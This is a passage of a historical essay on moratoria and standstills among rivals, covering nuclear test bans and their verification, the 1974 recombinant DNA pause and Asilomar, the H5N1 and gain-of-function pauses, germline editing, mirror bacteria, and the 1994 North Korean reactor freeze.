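In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75. American officials thought this would allow Soviet underground tests of up to about 19 kilotons, but at the site that later became the Soviet Union's main testing ground, the limit would have been about 2.5 kilotons.

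Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another difficulty. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. He calculated that this might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, though an American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned to learn that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The method also proved very difficult in practice. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig the cavity.

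These disputes were about acceptable risk as well as detection. Seismologists could estimate how many small tests a network might miss, but they had no special authority on how many the United States could tolerate. Edward Teller, a leading weapons scientist, thought any undetected testing would be dangerous. Secretary of State Christian Herter was willing to accept an imperfect system if it gave the Soviet Union enough reason not to cheat.

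### Twenty inspections or three

The American proposal of February 1960 included a quota of about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the proposal's seismic magnitude limit, but it refused to commit to a quota and wanted a moratorium on tests below the limit as well. By spring the main issues left for the leaders, who planned to meet in Paris in May, were the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared.

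The Soviet Union later offered three inspections a year, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. The Americans lowered their demand to between eight and ten. President John Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

The two sides disagreed about the purpose of inspections, which made the gap between them harder to close than it looks. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His concern illustrates the trade-off between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since Eisenhower's government hoped they would open up Soviet society. Yet better seismology would soon have left the inspectors with very few suspicious events to visit.

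### How the moratorium came apart

Eisenhower's one-year halt was due to end in October 1959. *Time* reported that he extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. He then announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that it would end on 31 December. After that, the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing and was committed only to giving notice first. It would continue its weapons research in the laboratory. The halt still lasted another 20 months because none of the three countries wanted to be the first to test.

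France had never joined the moratorium, and on 13 February 1960 it exploded its first nuclear device, with a yield of 60 to 70 kilotons, in Algeria. The moratorium had no equivalent of the naval escalator clause, so the parties had no agreed way to respond to an outsider. In March 1961 the Soviet negotiator called the French tests a serious obstacle and accused the Americans of prolonging the talks while France did NATO's research. The French tests were probably more a pretext for the Soviet decision to resume testing than a cause of it. American analysts who examined the decision did not list France among the Soviet motives.

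The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and the White House (1961) recalled its negotiator from Geneva. The first explosion came on 1 September. The series ran to more than 50 tests, according to Time's *The Grimmest Meeting*. The largest, on 30 October, remains the most powerful man-made explosion. Its yield was about 50 megatons, though American analysts first estimated 58.

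A week after the Soviet Union resumed testing, American intelligence agencies assessed the decision in the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Moscow had decided in late July to resume, but that workers had been preparing the test sites "for many months" in case it did. The Soviet military wanted to test new designs, most urgently for missile defense, and Khrushchev wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin. The analysts also believed that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it had not done so by July or August, Soviet leaders had to decide whether to go first.

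The Soviet promise covered only explosions, the most visible step in weapons development, so preparing for tests did not break it. A panel led by Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had used the moratorium to do much of the preliminary research for the test series that followed.

It is less clear how much warning Washington had. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies had assessed whether the Soviet Union might be testing in secret. Their judgment about the site preparations dates from after the first explosion, so it does not prove that they understood the preparations in time. They had no trouble detecting the explosions themselves. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian A-Tests* reports that in October the White House admitted it had not announced every test it detected, in order to protect its detection methods. To get better warning of future tests, the United States proposed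 in 1962 that leaders regularly declare that no test preparations were under way, and that each side could inspect the other's declared test sites. The Soviet Union refused.

### Why the American response took until April

The United States set off a small underground nuclear explosion on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first of the renewed Soviet tests.

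Part of the delay came from observing the moratorium too strictly. A former laboratory director told Richards that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore could not even buy cable, because the purchase might have looked like preparation to break the moratorium. The White House did not ask the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby test plan until 8 August 1961, according to the document list in the State Department's *August 1961*. The Pentagon sought Kennedy's approval for a comprehensive test program on 9 October. The State Department's *October 1961* records that a day later the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was still writing to Kennedy about the technical aspects of testing in Nevada, at Eniwetok in the Pacific and from the air. Each test also needed aircraft and instruments in place, or the scientists would learn little from it.

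Kennedy also had political reasons to wait. World opinion opposed fallout, and he chose to hold off on atmospheric testing after underground tests had begun. The eight months were therefore longer than the technical work alone would have taken.

The Soviet Union gained from its head start. Bethe's panel found that Soviet weapons had become considerably more powerful for their weight. But the intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that new designs could enter service within a few months, and the White House said it was confident in the size of the American stockpile. The United States was caught unprepared but had time to recover, because turning test results into weapons takes time and it already had plenty of weapons.

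### Banning what others could see

Eisenhower had proposed a simpler bargain in April 1959, which would ban tests in the ocean and the lower atmosphere, where other countries could detect them, and leave the rest for later. Khrushchev rejected this because the Americans could go on testing underground, and he held to that position until the summer of 1963. By then both countries had resumed large test series, radioactivity had risen worldwide, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. On 2 July Khrushchev agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without a moratorium on underground tests.

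American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in only ten days. Their governments signed it on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. The treaty also forbids any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no time limit, but a party can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It has no control posts or inspectors, and each country monitors the others with its own equipment.

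The exception for underground tests reflected the limits of that equipment. American and British experts had concluded in March 1962 that they could detect about 125 shallow seismic events a year in the Soviet Union from outside the country. They could locate each to within 10 to 20 kilometers, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), but could rarely tell what had caused it. A complete ban also faced opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, who wanted to continue testing regardless of how well tests could be detected. Richards and Zavales doubt that a complete ban would have passed the Senate even if Khrushchev had agreed on inspections.

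The treaty sharply reduced fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. They shifted their effort to testing that the treaty still allowed, as navies had done earlier when they turned from battleships to cruisers.

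The technical case for exempting underground tests soon weakened. In 1963 seismologists reported that most of the earthquakes they studied produced surface waves, which travel along the ground, five to ten times larger than those from comparable explosions. By the late 1960s, comparing surface waves and using better instruments gave the United States the monitoring ability it had wanted in 1963. The formal negotiations that produced a complete ban began only in 1994. A ban that covers only detectable tests needs revising when detection improves, but by then the laboratories and armed forces had built their programs around underground testing.

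### Paying to stay ready

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: an extensive underground test program, well-funded laboratories, better monitoring, and the means to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union did so again. Kennedy agreed to these conditions, which Seaborg later called "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament", and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

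To meet the last condition, engineers converted three Air Force jets into flying laboratories, and crews rehearsed atmospheric tests that they hoped never to carry out. Between rehearsals, scientists used the planes to study solar eclipses. The program ended in 1975, when a Soviet return to atmospheric testing no longer seemed likely. Such readiness reduces what a rival would gain from a breakout, and it doesn't violate the agreement. But it closely resembles the Soviet preparations before September 1961, so the rival has to judge whether it is a precaution or the start of a breakout.

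### The informal halt in 2026

The halt in nuclear testing again depends on matching declarations. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, fewer than a dozen nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty opened for signature, six of them by North Korea. The Soviet Union's last acknowledged test was in 1990, the United States' in 1992 and China's in 1996.

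President Donald Trump put this halt in doubt in October 2025 by ordering nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators in March 2026 that the government had not decided what this would involve, and he did not rule out full underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. He accused Russia and China of secret underground tests and said the Chinese yields reached hundreds of tons. Both countries deny the accusations, and some experts have challenged them.

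The treaty's monitoring network, designed around 170 seismic stations, is far more sensitive than the one the experts imagined in 1958, but the dispute over hiding tests in cavities has resumed, now about smaller explosions. A cavity that reduced the apparent size of a 300-ton explosion tenfold would make it look like a 30-ton one. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), set off conventional explosives in Nevada to improve its detection of small tests. Engineers had dug a large cavity about 300 meters underground to imitate a muffled nuclear blast, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

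AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reported that Russia has said it will resume nuclear testing only if the United States does so first. In November 2026 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov urged nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoriums but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* (2026). Days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

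## Pauses agreed among rival biology laboratories

Governments negotiated the naval and nuclear standstills, but biologists have twice paused a line of research by agreement among themselves, in 1974 and 2012, without a treaty or inspectors. Their laboratories were also rivals. The first to publish a result gets most of the credit, so a laboratory that stops alone may lose the credit for years of work to a competitor.

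### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. She intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he and Mertz gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

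Their decision did not bind anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed that bacteria would copy foreign DNA carried on plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Other laboratories began asking for the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked."

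In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter signed by 11 scientists, including Cohen and Boyer. It asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria the ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics when their strain could not already do so, or combining resistances in ways not found in nature
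- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

The letter asked only for careful thought about work with other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

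Some Europeans suspected that the pause was a trick. The Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann remembered a colleague complaining that the Americans were running "a closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their first results while telling everyone else to stop (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Germany had distrusted Churchill's naval holiday for a similar reason. Berg invited the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner to help organize the meeting because he thought non-Americans had to share in writing its recommendations. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States.

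Many scientists protested against the letter, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helped that the pause covered only part of the field and that a meeting was already planned. The field was also small, and a few laboratories supplied the plasmids and enzymes, so a scientist who wanted to break the pause might have to reveal the plan to a signer of the letter. Unlike a government secretly building a weapon, a scientist also had to publish the results to gain anything from them, which would have exposed the violation.

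### From a pause to graded rules

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California on 24 February 1975. They concluded that most of the research on recombinant DNA should resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

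| Risk level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| **Low** | No drawing up liquids by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| **Moderate** | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| **High** | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

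This compromise became much easier when scientists at the meeting realized they could breed weakened bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory, which might make an escape many orders of magnitude less dangerous. The conference still put off experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms or with toxin genes, as well as large-scale work (more than ten liters) on products that might cause harm. Everything else could restart, seven months after the letter.

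Cohen voted against the organizers' document, as did James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*).

In June 1976 the NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter guidelines, which graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and the weakness of the *E. coli* and its plasmid or virus from EK1 to EK3 (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). Inserting random fragments of bird DNA, for example, required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system, in which no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. If researchers first purified the fragment to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, they could lower either requirement by one level.

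The guidelines also banned six kinds of experiment, including any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. But they required a review at least once a year, so scientists who thought a rule too strict could challenge it with evidence. The NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978, and by 2015 few constraints were left, according to Grace.

### Grants, journals and the race for insulin

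The guidelines made compliance, previously a matter of reputation, a condition of funding. An applicant for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazards and describe the precautions, and the scientists who judged the application checked both. A committee at the applicant's institution also had to certify the facilities. NIH sent the rules to about 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). It also asked journal editors to have authors describe their precautions in their papers, a weaker measure than refusing to publish work that broke the rules.

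The guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but privately funded research remained exempt. This mattered little in 1975, because the technique had no practical use yet. But Stanford had already applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

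In early 1977, during a race to make insulin in bacteria, a researcher at UCSF copied rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for about another month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time thought it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

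The rules would have required Genentech to use a P4 laboratory for natural human DNA, so the company paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. By September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin. The switch probably reduced the danger, because people worried about unknown fragments of natural DNA, and an artificial gene had none.

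### What the Asilomar organizers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but they did not. Critics have since argued that the scientists defined the question as one of laboratory safety, which only they had the expertise to answer, and kept out people whom the technology might affect.

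The organizers also had a conflict of interest, since they were judging whether their own research could restart. Berg knew about Stanford's patent application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks, so most participants never heard of it. The patent eventually earned the two universities and the inventors about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

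Baltimore wanted a narrow agenda because ethical and political questions might obscure the technical ones. The participants had three and a half days to decide whether particular experiments could resume, and were unlikely to settle the future of human genetics as well. The meeting was not secret. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts 16 journalists there, and one session covered legal and social questions. The NIH later discussed its draft guidelines at public meetings and consulted specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

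This is a good defense of the narrow agenda, which probably helped the scientists agree at all. It is a weaker defense of the choice of whom to invite, because the participants could have listened to Signer without resolving every issue he raised. It doesn't excuse not mentioning the patent, which outsiders needed to know about to judge the scientists' advice.

Scientists have mostly remembered Asilomar as a success. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's main legacy is less its rules than the idea that scientists can govern themselves. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training cited principles drafted at the same conference center.

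### Sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as humans do. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work.

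On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced a 60-day pause in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*. The 39 signers would do no research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said the work was safe and that they wanted time to explain its benefits.

The organizers also wanted to keep the government from stopping the research, a worry Fouchier acknowledged, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded both studies, said the researchers had been concerned about an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was far too short to work out an international plan.

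The signers extended the pause, and after almost eight months three of the leading flu researchers argued that scientists with approval from their governments should resume the research. The pause formally ended on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began. It stopped new experiments but did not keep existing findings from spreading. During the pause, the advisory board changed its mind and backed full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

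The signers did not all restart together. Their closing letter said that scientists should wait if their country had not yet decided on its conditions for the work, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. This applied to the United States, the largest funder of flu research. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that researchers in the Netherlands, Canada and China could start again. American scientists had to wait longer than these rivals, but only four weeks passed before the American rules followed.

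Those rules set seven conditions for funding, including that the virus could arise in nature and that there was no safer way to answer the same question. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers the first of these the most important, because studying a virus that nature would never produce creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural outbreak.

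Funders did even more to sustain this pause than they had in the 1970s. On the day of the announcement, the NIH said that it and the other American agencies that conducted or funded such work would observe the pause. An American laboratory that wanted to break it to get ahead of its rivals would have needed another source of money for expensive research with no obvious product to sell.

### The American funding pause of 2014 to 2017

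In 2014 American government laboratories reported that workers had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House paused federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The scientists had not agreed to this pause. A group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that such work was safe and essential, while another group wanted it curtailed until someone had measured the risks.

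The pause exempted work that an agency head judged "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. It lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, adopted a review process for its own grants.

The scope of the pause depended largely on who interpreted its terms. The NIH ruled that a coronavirus project it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause. At a 2021 hearing, Senator Rand Paul and Fauci shouted at each other over whether the project had been "gain-of-function" research. Epstein points out that Paul used the term for any work that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required special review.

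The review process that followed examined only four proposals in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the process was missing most of the research, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. Like the 1976 guidelines, the rules left out privately funded research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for this kind of dangerous research until the government had written a new policy.

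### He Jiankui and the limits of a norm

The gene-editing tool CRISPR raised the possibility of germline editing, which changes embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. *Trust in Science* observes that scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal talks, then a published call for restraint and then a conference. The conference was an international summit in Washington in December 2015, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of its hosts. Baltimore chaired the organizing committee, which stated that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

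In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the girls would resist infection. He made the announcement just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, where scientists condemned the work.

He had avoided the usual checks. Chinese investigators said that he had raised the money himself, evaded oversight and used a forged ethics certificate. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had raised a public alarm. In 1974 it had helped that the field was small and its scientists knew one another, but here those ties meant only that colleagues heard about the plan. He announced his result in online videos, so he didn't need a journal's approval.

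His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practicing medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China later made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. These measures may well have deterred others, but they could not undo the births, including that of a third edited child in 2019.

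In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. They wanted each country to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed.

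The proposal would have moved the promise from scientists to governments, which can license clinics and prosecute people. It would not have been a treaty, and a country could have declined to join. Governments never adopted it as a common commitment. In May 2025 three international biotechnology and medical societies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year an American startup, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million to research heritable editing, from the kind of investors that biologists had not faced in 1974.

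### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. Proteins, for example, use left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

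In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create them, and on funders not to fund the attempt, unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. The scientists thought that success was probably at least a decade away, so nobody had to abandon a finished result or a profitable product. By contrast, laboratories were already requesting the plasmids when Berg and his colleagues called for their pause.

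Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but by 2026 no treaty specifically prohibited making mirror bacteria. Epstein notes that the American rules issued in 2024 covered modified pathogens but not a dangerous organism built from scratch. The harder disagreement is over how early to stop. Mirror-image proteins might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make them much easier to produce. But building one would also be a large step toward a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, while others think that would give up useful drugs to prevent something still far off.

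## North Korea's reactor freeze and Iran's nuclear deal: stopping in exchange for supply

North Korea and Iran agreed to limit their nuclear work in return for benefits, whereas the biologists put off their experiments without compensation. When North Korea agreed in 1994 to stop producing plutonium, the United States promised it fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Both standstills were lopsided because the United States stopped none of its own nuclear work. North Korea's and Iran's restraint depended on receiving what they had been promised, so either side could default.

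### What North Korea froze

A reactor makes plutonium as it burns uranium fuel. To use the plutonium in a bomb, a country has to remove the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step known as reprocessing. By the early 1990s North Korea had a 5-megawatt (electric) reactor at Yongbyon and a reprocessing plant nearby. It was also building reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. All three designs used graphite and natural uranium, so North Korea could fuel them from its own mines.

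In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea kept them out of two suspected waste sites, threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and in the spring of 1994 unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor. The Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon. It expected the strike to succeed but feared it would start a war on the peninsula. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and returned with North Korea's offer of a freeze.

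The two governments signed a four-page deal in Geneva on 21 October. The text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), gave North Korea one month to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities". In practice this meant the three reactors, the reprocessing plant and a fuel factory. The unloaded rods were to stay in storage in North Korea until the two governments found a way to dispose of them without reprocessing them there.

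IAEA inspectors could monitor the frozen sites throughout the freeze. At other declared plants, they could carry out only the inspections needed to keep their monitoring unbroken. Routine inspections there would resume once there was a contract for the new reactors. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete, so inspectors could confirm that the frozen plants were idle but not how much plutonium the country already had. They also had no practical means of searching for undeclared plants. The Americans accepted these limits because stopping future production seemed more urgent than accounting for past production.

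### Two schedules

The United States set up a consortium with South Korea and Japan, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the oil and reactors. The new reactors would use ordinary water instead of graphite. American officials considered this type harder to exploit for weapons, according to *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The reactors would also need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad.

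| | North Korea's steps | Steps by the United States and KEDO |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one month** | Freeze the reactors and related plants, admit monitors | Written assurances, given the day before signing |
| **Within three months** | Reduce barriers to trade | Begin oil deliveries, reduce barriers to trade |
| **Within six months** | Keep the freeze | Make "best efforts" to conclude a reactor contract |
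| **After the contract** | Let routine inspections resume at plants outside the freeze | Build the reactors |
| **Each year until the first reactor was complete** | Keep the freeze | Supply oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| **With much of the project complete** | Account for all nuclear material, past and present | Only then deliver the key nuclear components |
| **On completion (target 2003)** | Finish dismantling the frozen plants | Hand over reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts |

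North Korea kept its fuel rods and plants until it had the reactors, and KEDO withheld the reactors' nuclear components until North Korea had accounted for its nuclear material. But the freeze took a month and the reactors would take most of a decade, so North Korea had to keep its program frozen for years in return for a promise, with oil as its only regular compensation.

The reactor project fell behind schedule almost at once. Negotiators did not conclude the supply contract until December 1995, eight months late. The contract gave North Korea 20 years to repay the cost without interest, and made the delivery schedule and North Korea's steps "mutually conditional", according to USIA (1995). Preliminary work at the site lasted from 1997 through most of 1999, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*. The reference entry *Agreed Framework* dates the start of construction on the first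 reactor to August 2002, when both reactors should have been nearly ready.

In 1998 senators met to ask why KEDO was $47 million in debt and also behind on its oil deliveries, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*. North Korea had accused the United States of failing to honor the agreement and had begun maintenance work at the idle reprocessing plant. The maintenance produced no plutonium but made a restart easier, so it served as a warning while still letting North Korea back down.

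Much of the trouble came from Washington. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. The deal was an executive agreement that did not need Senate approval, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that Congress still played a critical role in carrying it out. Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, had promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but those powers did not include spending money that Congress refused to provide.

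The supplier was also worried, because some reports alleged that North Korea was reselling the oil abroad. Jones (1999) addressed these reports in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testimony to a House committee. At a hearing the same year, published as *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, the committee heard that KEDO was meeting at least 45 percent of North Korea's need for heavy fuel oil. That dependence gave the suppliers leverage, but it also meant that every late delivery hurt North Korea.

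### The collapse in 2002

A country can also make a bomb from uranium, without a reactor. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction, but centrifuges can raise that share to the roughly 90 percent suitable for a weapon. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller and easier to hide than a reactor. By 2002, American intelligence had evidence that North Korea was buying equipment for a centrifuge plant.

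In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang. The Americans reported that the North Koreans had admitted to an enrichment program, but North Korea later denied having said so. The freeze covered only the graphite reactors and the plants that served them. Another clause addressed enrichment indirectly. In it, North Korea promised to "consistently take steps" to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries had renounced enrichment plants. Inspectors monitored the plutonium sites daily, but nobody was checking whether North Korea kept its promise on enrichment.

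KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November 2002, and the White House welcomed the decision (Brookings 2006). In December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It also restarted the small reactor and reprocessed the stored fuel rods. KEDO suspended work on the new reactors in late 2003 and ended the project in May 2006. North Korea tested a nuclear device that October.

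The order of these events counts against the decision to stop the oil. A uranium plant was probably years from producing enough for a bomb, while North Korea could reprocess the rods within months. The United States stopped the oil in response to the uranium program, which led North Korea to turn back to the rods, and Washington had no good way to keep them in storage. Defenders of the cutoff can argue that no government could keep supplying a country it had caught cheating, and that Congress would soon have stopped funding the oil. Suspending only the reactors, which were years from completion anyway, might have met that objection while keeping the inspectors in place.

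### Who broke the deal

According to the United States, North Korea was secretly developing a second way to make nuclear weapons while receiving supplies in exchange for shutting down the first. KEDO said it ended the project because of North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to perform its side of the supply agreement.

In the North Korean account, the United States defaulted first. The reactors were years behind schedule, and the oil was sometimes late. Both governments had promised to reduce trade barriers within three months, but the United States kept most of its sanctions until 2000. It had also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but in January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil".

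Both accounts are largely true. The American delays are publicly documented, and North Korea did have an enrichment program, since it showed a centrifuge plant to visiting American scientists in 2010. How far the program had got by 2002 is less certain. In 2007 an American intelligence official told senators that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire the technology, but only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

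The purchases seem to have begun in the late 1990s, after deliveries had started to slip but before Bush took office. North Korea may have wanted enrichment as insurance against a supplier it distrusted, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb, and the purchases are consistent with either motive. The United States could have made up for its late oil deliveries by sending more, but North Korea's secret enrichment undermined the purpose of the agreement.

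### What the freeze was worth

The frozen plants could have produced enough plutonium for several weapons a year, according to the *Agreed Framework* entry. The CIA gave Congress better figures in November 2002: the small reactor would make about 6 kilograms a year and the two larger ones about 275 kilograms together. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb.

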